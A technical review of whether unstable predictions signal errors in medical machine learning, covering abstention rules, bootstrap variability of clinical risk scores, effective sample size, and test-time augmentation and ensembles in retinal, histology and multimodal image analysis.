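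The certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same within the radius, not that it is correct. In the paper's guarantee for abstention, "incorrect" means different from what the smoothed classifier would return with unlimited copies. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the method with 100 copies abstained on 12% of the images and classified 65% correctly. The remaining 23% or so passed the test but were misclassified.

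In medicine, a prediction can even be wrong because it stays the same. A small hemorrhage in a retinal photograph might alter only 100 pixels by a tenth of their range. If a healthy photograph had a certificate with a radius of 1.0, the classifier would provably still call the eye healthy after the hemorrhage appeared. Adding more noise can increase the radius, but it also hides real detail. In the ImageNet tests, accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.0. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes smoothing as evening out jagged parts of the decision boundary and notes that later papers have reported negative results.

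Abstention also depends on how much computing power the developer has. When Cohen and colleagues increased the number of noisy copies from 100 to 10,000, abstentions fell from 12% to 1%. Most of the original abstentions therefore happened because there were too few runs to establish the most common prediction, not because the classifier was evenly split on the image.

### Abstaining because a decision is arbitrary

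Black and colleagues apply the same statistical test to retrained models instead of noisy images. Their selective ensemble returns the majority answer if the majority is large enough and abstains otherwise. With a permitted failure rate of 5%, an ensemble of five models always abstains, because even a unanimous vote could be a coincidence. With ten models and two possible answers, nine must agree. The ensemble is guaranteed either to abstain or, with at least 95% probability, to return the answer that most retrainings would give. Black and colleagues point out that this answer can be wrong, and they describe avoiding inconsistent predictions and avoiding uncertain ones as different goals.

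Their results for warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose varies widely between patients, show the difference. Single networks trained with different seeds disagreed about 9.8% of the patients in the test set. Selective ensembles of ten networks never contradicted each other and abstained on only 5.0%. Their error rate on the patients they answered for was about 30.5%, compared with 31.2% for ordinary ensembles, which answered for everyone. These figures imply that ordinary ensembles were wrong about roughly 44% of the patients on whom the selective ones abstained. Unstable predictions were therefore more likely to be wrong, but there were too few of them for abstention to lower the error rate much, and nearly all the remaining errors were predictions on which the networks largely agreed.

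Cooper and colleagues obtained a larger gain by perturbing the training sample and abstaining more often. They trained 101 models on bootstrap samples and abstained if self-consistency was below 0.75, so they accepted a prediction only if at most 14 models disagreed with the majority. On census records used to predict income, single models had an error rate of 17%. The error rate was 8% on the accepted cases and close to 40% on the rejected ones. In a second version, each of the 101 models was itself an ensemble. The predictions were more stable and the method abstained less often, but the error rate on accepted cases rose to 14% because averaging had made some incorrect predictions stable.

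For Cooper and colleagues, the main reason to abstain is that an unstable prediction is arbitrary, whether or not it is accurate. They fitted 100 models to data on whether people released from prison had reoffended. All 100 gave the same answer for one person but split evenly over another, so the second person's classification depended entirely on which model the developer chose. In medicine, a patient could similarly receive a drug because of a random seed. No doctor could justify that decision to the patient, even if the model were right as often as any alternative.

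One objection is that an arbitrary choice does little harm when the two options are about equally good, as they are for a patient whose true risk is at the threshold. Developers could also remove much of the arbitrariness without abstaining by using the majority vote of a large ensemble, which would usually give the same answer after retraining. Cooper and colleagues reply that a majority vote gives an answer even when the models are almost evenly split.

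Abstention still leaves some arbitrariness, because two clinicians may decide the same case differently. But a clinician can give reasons and consult the patient, which isn't possible when a random seed determines the decision.

Abstention rates can also differ between groups. In the census data, predictions for men were less consistent than those for women, so the method abstained on men more often. Cooper and colleagues prefer this to making less accurate and more arbitrary predictions for one group, and they rarely saw such differences in their other datasets.

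### Errors that every run repeats

Suppose a share *v* of the runs disagree with the majority about a patient, and let *r* be the probability that the majority is right. A randomly chosen run is wrong if it dissents from a correct majority or joins an incorrect one:

Error = *r v* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *v*)

The table gives the resulting error rates.

| Probability that the majority is right | No dissent | 10% dissent | 30% dissent | 50% dissent |
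|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 18% | 34% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 42% | 46% | 50% |
| 40% | 60% | 58% | 54% | 50% |

Instability is a strong sign of error in the first row and a weak one in the second. In the third, stable predictions are the most likely to be wrong. Jiang and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by assuming that *r* equals 1 − *v*, which would make a unanimous majority always right.

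The third row can describe patients for whom the training data are misleading. If a hospital records a disease only when a doctor orders the test for it, patients who rarely get the test will appear healthy. Bootstrap samples are drawn from those same records, and changing the random seed does not correct them, so the refitted models will all predict low risk for these patients. A missing predictor or an unsuitable type of model can also give all the refitted models the same bias.

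Adding ten times as many patients of the same kind would reduce the spread between refitted models to about a third, but the bias would remain. As the dataset grows, a larger share of the errors will therefore be stable across refits.

Chance in the outcome produces stable errors even without bias. When a patient's risk is correctly estimated at 50%, either prediction, however stable, has an even chance of being wrong. In Rabanser's simulation, predictions were unstable exactly where the outcome was hardest to predict, but the classifier's threshold was 50%, so the most unpredictable cases were also the nearest to the boundary. With a threshold of 10%, those cases are far from it. Rabanser lists both irreducible noise and the limits of the model type among five reasons why real selective classifiers fall short of an ideal one, which accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one.

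### The flip rate mixes distance with spread

If a patient's reruns are roughly normally distributed with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and the original prediction is on the same side of the threshold *t* as the mean, then

Flip rate ≈ Φ(−|*m* − *t*| / *s*)

The flip rate therefore depends only on the ratio of distance to spread. The table applies the formula to four invented patients, using a 10% threshold.

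| Patient | Mean predicted risk | Standard deviation | Distance ÷ spread | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.1% | 0.2 points | 0.5 | 31% |
| B | 12.5% | 5 points | 0.5 | 31% |
| C | 40% | 15 points | 2 | 2% |
| D | 50% | 1 point | 40 | 0% |

Patients A and B have the same flip rate for different reasons. The models agree closely about A's risk, which is almost at the threshold. If that estimate is right, treating and not treating A are about equally good, so the patient's wishes can reasonably decide. For B, the middle 95% of reruns range from about 3% to 22%, and a better model or another test could change the recommendation substantially. A rule that abstains on high flip rates would send both patients to a clinician without showing whether the risk is close to the threshold or the estimate is unstable.

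Patient C would rarely trigger the rule, even though the risk estimates range from about 11% to 69%. That is reasonable if the doctor uses the estimate only to decide whether to treat, but not if the doctor also uses it to explain the risk to the patient. Patient D's prediction is completely stable, but the outcome is as likely to happen as not.

A single run gives an estimate of the distance from the threshold, so reruns mainly add information about the spread of predictions. Black and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network's confidence did not reliably indicate whether its prediction would change with a new seed, so the spread may well contain information that confidence lacks. To show that instability is a useful warning, a study therefore has to compare it with the predicted risk from one run, which requires no reruns.

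## How stable are individual risk scores, and are the stable ones more accurate?

A risk model can be stable for a population but very unstable for the individuals in it. Riley and Collins showed this with simulated people whose risk depended on a single predictor. They used lasso regression, which shrinks or removes the effects of weak predictors, and added ten irrelevant variables that a model could pick up by chance. With 5,000 people per model instead of 100, the range containing 95% of the models' average predictions shrank from 16 percentage points to 2. Calibration curves, which reflect the whole distribution of predictions, scattered widely at 100 people and began to settle at about 385. For a low-risk subgroup, models built on 100 people gave average risks mostly between 10 and 30%. Individual predictions needed the most data, and even with 5,000 people, someone with a true risk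 of 50% could receive an estimate about ten percentage points too high or too low.

A sample of 385 is large enough to estimate the overall risk in this population to within five percentage points, which Riley and Collins consider a minimum for developing a model. A study can therefore meet a sensible sample-size rule and still produce unreliable predictions for individuals. The same happened with real data from 752 patients in GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. That sample met the minimum for a model with seven predictors, but across bootstrap refits, a patient with an estimated 40% risk of death could receive estimates from about 20% to 60%.

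Riley and colleagues call the models that other samples would have produced a "multiverse", and they show that developers can easily overlook how much these models differ. Their model from 500 GUSTO-I patients had an AUROC of 0.82, slightly higher than the 0.80 of the model from all 40,830. When they refitted the smaller model to bootstrap samples, the AUROC stayed between 0.77 and 0.82, even though individual predictions varied widely. The AUROC summarizes the ranking of all patients, so large changes for some of them barely affect it. With a decision threshold of 10%, some patients whose original estimate was 20% had a flip rate of 15 to 20%.

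The type of model and its settings also matter. On the 752 patients, refitted lasso models differed from the original by 1.9 points on average. The difference was 4.7 points for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, when Riley and Collins kept the software's default settings. A patient with an original estimate of 10% from that forest could receive anything from 0 to 50% after refitting. (Restricting the depth of the trees brought the average difference down to 1.9 points.)

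### When the choice of model matters more than the sample

A very large dataset can make refitted models agree but still leave open how the model should be built. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, used the records of almost 3.9 million patients to build six versions of QRISK, a score that guides statin prescriptions in England. The first version had the predictors of QRISK2, which doctors were using at the time. The next four added, in turn, the extra predictors of QRISK3, other predictors such as anxiety and alcohol abuse, the calendar date, and the region. The last version filled in missing measurements with plausible individual values instead of averages.

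Among women with a risk of 9 to 10% in the first version, the middle 95% of risks in the last version ranged from 4.4 to 16.3%. A measure similar to the AUROC rose only from 0.86 to 0.87. The first version had little sampling uncertainty, with an average 95% confidence interval of 9.1 to 9.9% for these women, so a developer who checked it only by retraining on bootstrap samples would have judged it very stable.

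When Pate and colleagues applied the results to England's population in 2016, the last version moved 3.8 million people from above the 10% statin threshold to below it, or 57% of everyone who had been above it. (The paper's abstract says these people would become eligible for statins, but its results show that they would lose eligibility.) Nearly all of the change came from the calendar date, because cardiovascular disease had become about 4% less common each year and the first version did not account for this decline.

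Pate and colleagues want further work on whether changes in the database contributed to the trend. If the decline was real, the first version overestimated risk for people assessed in 2016. Every bootstrap refit would have repeated the overestimate, so retraining the same model could not have revealed it. This stable error would have put millions of people above the threshold. Adding the date gives the model new information that should change the prediction, so it is not a perturbation.

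Comparing different techniques can also reveal errors. In the thrombosis study by Yusufujiang and colleagues, ordinary logistic regression and a neural network both had an AUROC of 0.84 and looked well calibrated overall. At the 2% threshold, logistic regression missed 2% of the clots and the neural network missed 18%. These figures imply that the network put roughly 2,400 more patients below the threshold, and that about 8% of them had clots. The network therefore underestimated the risk for these patients as a group, and further testing was the right recommendation for them.

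For another patient, a random forest predicted a 3% risk and the neural network predicted 37%, but both are above the threshold, so the decision is the same.

### New patients or a new seed?

Miller and Blume retrained each model 100 times without changing the technique. They simulated patients with five predictors, only three of which were informative, and tested every model on the same 10,000 people. With 500 training patients, the techniques' average accuracy ranged from 72.4% to 73.8%. With 5,000, it was about 74% for all of them.

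Individual predictions differed much more. For people with a true risk of 40 to 50%, redrawing the 500 training patients produced intervals 49 points wide for the two-layer neural network and 26 points wide for ordinary logistic regression. Adding squares and products of the predictors to the regression increased its width to 41 points, slightly more than the 39 points for a one-layer network, even though the regression had only 21 adjustable parameters and the network had 281.

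With 500 training patients, changing the seed affected the neural networks much less than redrawing the data did, although Miller and Blume describe the two effects as similar. The table adds results for 5,000 training patients, for people in the same risk group. The last two columns show the width with new seeds divided by the width with redrawn data.

| Model | Redrawn data, 5,000 patients | New seeds only, 5,000 patients | Ratio at 5,000 | Ratio at 500 |
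|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, standard solver | 8 points | 0 points | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression, stochastic solver | 11 points | 11 points | 92% | 35% |
| One-layer neural network | 13 points | 7 points | 54% | 28% |
| Two-layer neural network | 15 points | 9 points | 60% | 28% |

Redrawing the patients and changing the seed had about equal effects only for logistic regression with a stochastic solver and 5,000 patients. In the neural networks, new seeds produced little more than half the width that redrawn patients did at 5,000 patients, and about a quarter at 500. The seed mattered relatively more in the larger dataset because additional patients mainly reduce the differences between samples. For the two-layer network, ten times as much data cut the width from 49 to 15 points with redrawn patients, but only from 14 to 9 with new seeds. Testing the seed alone is therefore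 most misleading in a small dataset.

The effect on decisions was smaller but followed the same pattern. With 5,000 training patients, the two-layer network's pairwise flip rate in this group was 0.16 with redrawn data and 0.07 with new seeds. The rate for ordinary logistic regression was 0.10 with redrawn data.

Neural networks were also less stable than logistic regression on the GUSTO-I data. The models were 92 to 93% accurate in one comparison, but this is weak evidence that they were equally good, because 7% of the patients died and a model that predicted survival for everyone would also have been 93% accurate. Miller and Blume also found similar cross-entropy, a score that penalizes confident wrong predictions.

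### How many similar patients stand behind a prediction?

Patients may find an interval width hard to interpret. *Effective sample size* (2023) proposes expressing the uncertainty as a number of patients instead. Suppose a doctor had observed *n* people exactly like the patient and used their death rate as the estimate. If the true risk is *p*, the variance of that estimate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The effective sample size is the *n* that would make this variance equal to the variance of the model's prediction:

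*n* = *p*(1 − *p*) / SD²

For a risk of 20% and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, *n* is 0.16/0.0016, or 100. The model's prediction is then about as precise as the death rate among 100 identical patients.

The original method works for standard regression models. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues extended it to machine learning in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions* (2025) by estimating the variance from 200 bootstrap refits. They fitted five types of model to 23,034 American patients from GUSTO-I. XGBoost, one of the five, is a widely used program that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and the elastic net is a form of regression related to the lasso. The last column of the table converts each median into the standard deviation it implies for a patient with a 7% risk.

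| Model | Median effective sample size | Implied standard deviation at 7% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 0.5 points |
| Elastic net | 1,930 | 0.6 points |
| XGBoost | 353 | 1.4 points |
| Neural network | 193 | 1.8 points |
| Random forest | 4 | 13 points |

All five models had an AUROC of 0.82 or 0.83 on 17,796 patients from other countries, so the large differences in stability barely affected how well they ranked patients.

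The figure for the random forest may exaggerate its instability for new patients. Thomassen and colleagues simulated new outcomes for the patients in the dataset, refitted the model and predicted the same patients' risks. A random forest can partly memorize its training patients' outcomes, so some of the variation in a patient's predicted risk may come from changes in that patient's own simulated outcome.

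Logistic regression had a high effective sample size because it applies one formula to everyone, so every patient in the data helps determine every prediction. For some very low-risk patients, the effective sample size exceeded the size of the whole dataset and reached 63,125. But the interpretation of effective sample size assumes that the model is correct.

Some predictions were uncertain even with logistic regression. The lowest effective sample size was 12, in a dataset of more than 23,000 people. Thomassen and colleagues suggest telling patients how many similar people their risk score is effectively based on. A patient might then ask whether any of those people were women, which could start a useful conversation about who the data represent.

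### Are stable predictions more often correct?

A risk score can be accurate in two senses. The estimate can be close to the patient's true risk, or the decision based on it can match what later happens to the patient. For the first sense, a standard formula links accuracy to stability. Averaged over retrainings,

Mean squared error = (average prediction − true risk)² + variance of the predictions

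If the average prediction is right, less stable estimates are further from the truth on average. This is why Riley and Collins expect instability to lead to poor calibration in new patients. Reruns show the variance but not the squared bias.

The link between stability and accuracy can be much weaker for decisions. Miller and Blume's simulation included patients with a true risk of 45%, below the decision threshold of about 53%. For these patients, predicting no disease is wrong 45% of the time, and predicting disease is wrong 55% of the time. With 500 training patients, the pairwise flip rate in this group was 0.30 for ordinary logistic regression and 0.40 for the two-layer network, so roughly 19% of the logistic models and 27% of the networks disagreed with the majority prediction of no disease. This gives error rates of about 47% and 48%. The network's predictions were spread almost twice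 as widely, but this added only about one percentage point to the error rate.

Abstaining on these patients would still help, because the overall error rate was about 27%. However, a developer could find most of them from a single run by looking for predicted risks near the threshold.

Adejumobi and Adeniya (2026), in *Decision-Calibrated Explainable AI for Reliability-Aware Clinical Predictions*, tested more directly whether stable predictions are correct. They compared logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network at predicting in-hospital death from MIMIC-IV, a database of critical care records. They measured overall performance on 13,074 patients and applied random perturbations to a subset of 1,000. They scored each case on how much the prediction changed and how consistently the same features accounted for it, then combined the scores to sort cases into three tiers: accept, accept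 with caution, and defer.

For logistic regression, stability and accuracy had a strong monotonic relationship, with more stable predictions more likely to be correct. XGBoost produced stable errors, a pattern that Adejumobi and Adeniya call "brittle stability". The neural network showed no consistent relationship between stability and accuracy, and changes in which features mattered did not reliably accompany wrong predictions. Adejumobi and Adeniya conclude that no single measure of stability can indicate reliability for every type of model.

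#### Why logistic regression behaves so predictably

Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs to get the patient's log odds, *L* = *b*₀ + Σ *b*ⱼ*x*ⱼ, and then converts them into a probability. Suppose a developer adds independent random noise with standard deviation σⱼ to each input *x*ⱼ. The log odds then vary with standard deviation

*s* = √( Σ *b*ⱼ²σⱼ² )

This formula does not include the patient's own values, so the spread *s* in log odds is the same for everyone. If the noise is normally distributed, the flip rate again depends on the distance from the threshold divided by *s*. The flip rate therefore ranks patients exactly as their distance from the threshold in log odds does, and a single run already gives that distance. The spread in the predicted probability is approximately *p*(1 − *p*)*s*, so it also depends only on the risk *p*. It is greatest at a risk of 50%, where the outcome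 is hardest to predict.

A well-calibrated logistic regression should produce a monotonic relationship, so finding one does not show that the reruns added information. The relationship is less exact if the noise varies between patients or the model includes interactions between predictors.

#### Why a tree model can be stable and wrong

A decision tree sorts patients into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether their systolic blood pressure is below 90. Everyone in the same group receives the same output. A small change in blood pressure can therefore change the output only if it crosses one of these cutoffs.

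Suppose a tree splits blood pressure at 90 and 110, and a patient's pressure is 97. If a developer adds noise with a standard deviation of 2, the value will fall below 90 in only about one in 4,000 runs. In practically every other run, the prediction stays the same, whether or not it is correct. If a second patient's pressure is 90.5, the noise will push it below 90 in about 40% of runs. That patient's prediction is much less stable but not necessarily less accurate. Stability under this noise depends on how close a patient is to a split, not on how much evidence supports the prediction.

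XGBoost combines many trees, so it has more splits than a single tree and its predictions change in smaller steps. The gaps between splits can still be wide where the training data are sparse. Above the highest split for a laboratory value, further increases do not change the prediction, so it can be perfectly stable for patients whose values are higher than almost anyone's in the data. Noise added only to measurements also leaves yes-or-no inputs, such as a previous diagnosis, unchanged.

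This mechanism could explain the stable errors in the MIMIC-IV study, but some may be due to chance in the outcome, which produces stable errors with any type of model.

Retraining a tree model on a new sample of patients can move its splits. In the study by Thomassen and colleagues, the median effective sample size for XGBoost was about a seventh of that for logistic regression. The same tree model can therefore be stable when noise is added to a patient's record but unstable when it is retrained.

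### What the studies show about abstention

Most of this research measures instability without testing whether a model should abstain because of it. Miller and Blume, Riley and Collins, and Thomassen and colleagues do not report how the error rate changes as a model withholds its least stable predictions. Their results show that two models with the same overall performance can give the same patient very different risk estimates, which is a good reason to check stability before choosing a model, even without a rule for abstaining on individual patients.

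Adejumobi and Adeniya come closest to testing such a rule, but their tiers combine stable predictions with stable explanations, so their results don't show how well a flip rate would work alone. The subset of 1,000 patients is also small for this purpose. If one in ten patients died, about 100 deaths would be split among three tiers. For XGBoost, stable errors could end up in the "accept" tier, where a clinician would have less reason to question them.

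Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, argue that when an estimate is very uncertain, doctor and patient may be justified in deciding together not to use the model. They describe a study of cancer patients who might need acute care after starting chemotherapy. In it, Fanconi and colleagues identified patients whose uncertainty interval included the 20% decision threshold and suggested getting more information before classifying them. Predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups, so such a rule could affect them more often.

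Uncertainty can also change a recommendation even when the model doesn't abstain. In an example about prostate cancer, a man would choose a biopsy if his risk was at least 5%. The fitted model put his risk at 5.1%, but the average over bootstrap refits was 4.7%, which favors no biopsy. Riley and colleagues recommend using the average because it accounts for uncertainty about the model. On this view, the average is enough to decide what to do now, and the spread helps to decide whether to look for more evidence first. If no further test or opinion is available, withholding the estimate does not make the decision easier.

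How much uncertainty is acceptable also depends on the patient. Riley and colleagues imagine a man with an estimated prostate cancer risk of 0.5% and an uncertainty interval of 0.1% to 10%. If he is 85 and has several other illnesses, he may reasonably decide against a biopsy. A healthy 40-year-old with the same interval might want more tests, because finding a cancer early could add many years to his life. A fixed cut-off on instability would give the same result for both men.

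## Does instability reveal errors in medical image analysis?

Medical imaging studies have tested the link between unstable predictions and errors more directly than risk score studies have. Several recent imaging studies also compare the signal from reruns with the model's plain confidence.

The idea became established in screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) placed dropout after every convolutional layer of a network, ran the network repeatedly on each photograph, and used the standard deviation of the predictions as the doubt score. On 53,576 test photographs, the network was right about 87% of the time. Referring the 20% of photographs with the highest scores raised accuracy on the rest to about 90%. They reported that ordinary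 confidence, used in the same way, did not consistently improve performance.

Test-time augmentation came soon after. According to a systematic review, *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* (2022), Ayhan and Berens made 128 cropped, resized or recolored copies of each retinal photograph and measured the interquartile range of the predictions. *Expert-validated estimation of diagnostic uncertainty for deep neural networks in diabetic retinopathy* (Ayhan, Kühlewein and colleagues, 2020) then compared this kind of uncertainty with the judgment of physicians, who also found the uncertain cases difficult. The score therefore seems to detect real ambiguity in the photograph. This may limit the benefit of deferral, since the clinician who receives these cases may struggle with them too.

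### Reruns against confidence in three eye diseases

The broadest comparison so far is the retinal benchmark that Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues published in November 2026. It combines more than 242,000 photographs from 32 public datasets and covers diabetic retinopathy, macular degeneration and glaucoma. Jebeli and colleagues used most of the photographs for training. The source datasets list fewer than 900 test photographs for glaucoma and about 1,400 for macular degeneration, and the team set aside a fifth of those for calibration.

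They tested three models. One used a general-purpose network pretrained on everyday images, and another used the same design pretrained on retinal photographs. The third used the general-purpose network but trained its final layer with focal loss, which gives extra weight to difficult examples and is meant to improve calibration. For each model, they ranked the test photographs by confidence and by the standard deviation across 50 dropout runs, 20 augmented views or five ensemble members. The table gives the AURC for each ranking. Its last column shows how augmentation changed the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower Brier scores are also better.

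| Disease | Model | Confidence | Dropout | Augmentation | Ensemble spread | Brier change with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma | General | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.042 | 0.106 | −0.034 |
| Glaucoma | Retinal | 0.055 | 0.056 | 0.053 | 0.071 | +0.003 |
| Glaucoma | Focal loss | 0.072 | 0.120 | 0.116 | 0.171 | −0.014 |
| Macular degeneration | General | 0.126 | 0.128 | 0.052 | 0.154 | −0.044 |
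| Macular degeneration | Retinal | 0.162 | 0.152 | 0.072 | 0.181 | −0.054 |
| Macular degeneration | Focal loss | 0.122 | 0.168 | 0.132 | 0.165 | −0.010 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | General | 0.167 | 0.178 | 0.184 | 0.190 | −0.001 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Retinal | 0.153 | 0.166 | 0.236 | 0.194 | +0.024 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Focal loss | 0.163 | 0.250 | 0.267 | 0.269 | +0.001 |

Augmentation clearly beat confidence in three of the nine rows, roughly tied with it in one and did worse in five. Dropout beat confidence in only one row, by a small margin. Ensemble spread did worse than confidence in all nine rows, and every confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

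AURC averages over all levels of coverage, including many that no hospital would choose. A department with limited staff might defer only the most doubtful 10% of photographs, so the next table shows the error rate on the remaining 90%.

| Disease | Model | Confidence | Dropout | Augmentation | Ensemble spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma | General | 14.5% | 14.6% | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Glaucoma | Retinal | 9.8% | 10.4% | 13.4% | 11.6% |
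| Glaucoma | Focal loss | 13.2% | 13.7% | 12.9% | 15.7% |
| Macular degeneration | General | 18.6% | 19.3% | 12.2% | 20.7% |
| Macular degeneration | Retinal | 21.0% | 21.0% | 14.2% | 23.0% |
| Macular degeneration | Focal loss | 17.9% | 19.5% | 17.9% | 20.1% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | General | 24.5% | 25.8% | 25.0% | 25.2% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Retinal | 22.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 24.3% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Focal loss | 23.8% | 26.4% | 26.2% | 26.3% |

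The retinal network's results for glaucoma show why both measures are useful. Augmentation had a marginally lower AURC than confidence but a higher error rate at 90% coverage (13.4% compared with 9.8%).

For diabetic retinopathy, each model would have had to abstain on at least 94% of the photographs to bring the error rate down to 5%, whichever score it used. Many of the wrong predictions must therefore have been both confident and stable.

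### A better score or a better prediction?

Augmentation produces a doubt score, but it also replaces the original prediction with an average over the altered views. Jebeli and colleagues calculated the AURC for augmentation from that average's errors. Suppose a single run misclassifies 20 of 100 photographs and the average misclassifies 12. Even if the doubt score ranked the photographs at random, the expected AURC would fall from 0.20 to 0.12.

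The Brier scores suggest that much of the gain arose in this way. Augmentation clearly outperformed confidence only in the three rows where it improved the Brier score most. For the general-purpose network on diabetic retinopathy, the Brier score barely changed and augmentation ranked errors worse than confidence did.

In macular degeneration, averaging over altered views may have helped mainly by correcting false positives, moving many healthy eyes back below the threshold. Jebeli and colleagues gave extra weight to the rarer class during training, which pushes a network toward predicting disease too often. Only about 8% of the photographs in the datasets that supplied the test images show macular degeneration. If the test images have a similar share, labeling every eye healthy would be wrong about 8% of the time. The general-purpose network was wrong 18.6% of the time, even after abstaining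 on the tenth of images where it was least confident.

That would also explain why the retinal network's AURC improved from 0.162 to 0.072 under augmentation even though its AUROC for macular degeneration fell considerably. The averaged predictions were worse at telling diseased eyes from healthy ones, but they could still produce fewer errors in total if most of the errors removed were false alarms. A developer could probably get a similar benefit without any reruns by recalibrating the model or moving the threshold. Because AURC counts a missed disease and a false alarm equally, the lower figure does not prove that screening became safer.

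A fairer test would keep the original prediction and ask which score better identifies its errors. Jebeli and colleagues do not report that comparison.

### Ensembles that share most of a network

The poor result for ensembles should be interpreted with similar caution, because the five members shared one frozen network and differed only in their final layers. Such a layer resembles a logistic regression, whose predictions hardly depend on the random seed, so the members' predictions were unlikely to differ much.

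In this design, the scores that most strictly isolated disagreement performed worst. Mutual information had a higher (worse) AURC than the standard deviation in all nine rows. The entropy of the averaged prediction, which mostly reflects how close that prediction is to 50%, did about as well as confidence from a single run.

Dropout had the same limitation, because Jebeli and colleagues applied it in the final layer, at a rate of 10%. Leibig and colleagues had applied it throughout the network at 20%, so the newer result does not refute theirs, but it does show that their finding may not hold for a modern pretrained model with dropout at the end.

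Ensembles of complete networks have done better in segmentation, the task of outlining a structure by classifying every pixel, or every voxel in a three-dimensional scan. In *SegWithU*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained five networks on different parts of the data and used mutual information as the doubt score. They compared this with a single-run score, the entropy of one network's prediction after temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence. The AURC values below are in units of 0.0001 because most voxels are easy to classify, which makes the values very small.

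| Scan | Entropy, single run | Dropout | Augmentation | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart MRI | 4.7 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| Brain tumor MRI | 0.53 | 1.96 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Liver CT | 1.6 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 0.96 |

The ensemble had a lower AURC than single-run entropy on all three tasks. On the brain scans, its outlines matched the true tumor slightly less well than the single run's, so better predictions cannot explain its lower AURC there. The liver result is weak evidence because it comes from only ten test cases. Dropout again ranked errors worse than a single run did.

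Fu and colleagues' own method had the lowest AURC on every task. It perturbs the features inside a frozen network, so the computationally heavy part runs only once, and it learns from labeled errors which perturbations matter. This shows that sensitivity to perturbation can provide useful information, but a hospital would need labeled scans to train the method.

### When altering the image makes the model worse

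The heart scans in the table above show the averaging problem in reverse. Augmentation reduced the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, from about 0.90 to 0.66. Its doubt score still separated wrong voxels from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.983, slightly higher than the ensemble's. Its AURC was the worst of the four because augmentation added so many errors.

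Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, found that averaging predictions over altered views of an image lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. He trained four types of model on each of three collections of small medical images and averaged predictions over 50 views that he had flipped, slightly rotated, cropped, blurred or changed in color. The largest drop was from 87.0% to 55.4%, for ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on images of colorectal tissue. The only improvement was from 74.2% to 75.8%, on images of skin lesions.

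Averaging more altered views restored only part of the lost accuracy, even with 100 views, which points to a systematic bias rather than random noise. (According to the abstract, more views make the damage worse, but for the convolutional networks the largest drop came with a single altered view.) Medeiros attributes the bias mainly to batch normalization, which rescales signals inside the network using averages from the training images. Those images were unaltered, so the averages did not fit the altered ones. Re-estimating the averages nearly removed the loss for ResNet-18 on blood cells but increased it on colorectal tissue. The mismatch in averages can only be part of the explanation, because logistic regression, which has no batch normalization, also lost 5 to 8 points on two of the collections.

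The images measured 28 by 28 pixels. At that size, a slight rotation or blur can erase the texture that identifies a tissue, so the correct answer may not be the same for the perturbed image.

In *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026), Chen, Foit and colleagues studied tissue at ordinary resolution and found much milder effects. They used only flips and quarter turns, which cannot change a diagnosis because a tissue sample has no right way up. One of their datasets was the colorectal collection from which Medeiros's small images derive. Augmentation improved average accuracy on all four of their tissue-patch datasets. On the hardest, with 31 classes, the gain was 0.5 percentage points for networks pretrained on tissue and 2.0 points for general-purpose ones.

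Chen and colleagues also found that augmentation mostly changed predictions whose original entropy was high, and that it corrected more of these than it spoiled. Entropy can be computed from a single run, so they could augment only the most uncertain images, about 13% of the total, and keep most of the benefit. How far the eight views moved an image's internal representation hardly predicted whether the answer would flip. Flips depended on the distance to the decision boundary relative to the spread in that direction, the same ratio that determines the flip rate of a risk score.

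These results make it less likely that prediction flips under rotation add much information beyond the model's confidence for tissue images. But the evidence is indirect, because Chen and colleagues used entropy to decide where augmentation would help and did not compare it with flip rate as a rule for abstaining. Medeiros measured accuracy and calibration, so his study does not show whether disagreement between views could have identified the errors.

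### Changing the colors or simply asking again

General-purpose models that accept both images and text can be unstable even when the input stays the same, because they generate answers partly at random. *Mutual Colormap Dependence* (Vohra, Jiang and Xu, 2026) separated this randomness from the effect of a perturbation. The researchers showed four models the same image in gray and in five color scales that kept brighter areas brighter, and told the models to ignore the colors. As a control, they asked about the gray version six times. The images were 64 chest X-rays, 16 other medical scans with 50 questions, and 200 microscope images in which the models had to count cell nuclei.

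GPT-5.4's nucleus counts varied almost as much as the measure allowed when the image's colors changed, with an entropy of 1.61 out of a possible 1.79. They varied just as much in the control, where the image stayed gray, so the results would have been misleading without it. Recoloring produced clearly more disagreement than repeating the gray image in only 5 of the 12 combinations of model and image set.

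Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved differently on the chest X-rays. Its answers hardly varied when Vohra and colleagues repeated a question in the same colors. But at least one color scale changed its majority answer on 29 of the 64 X-rays, compared with about 4 expected from repetition alone. A hospital that tested this model only by repeating questions would have judged it very stable.

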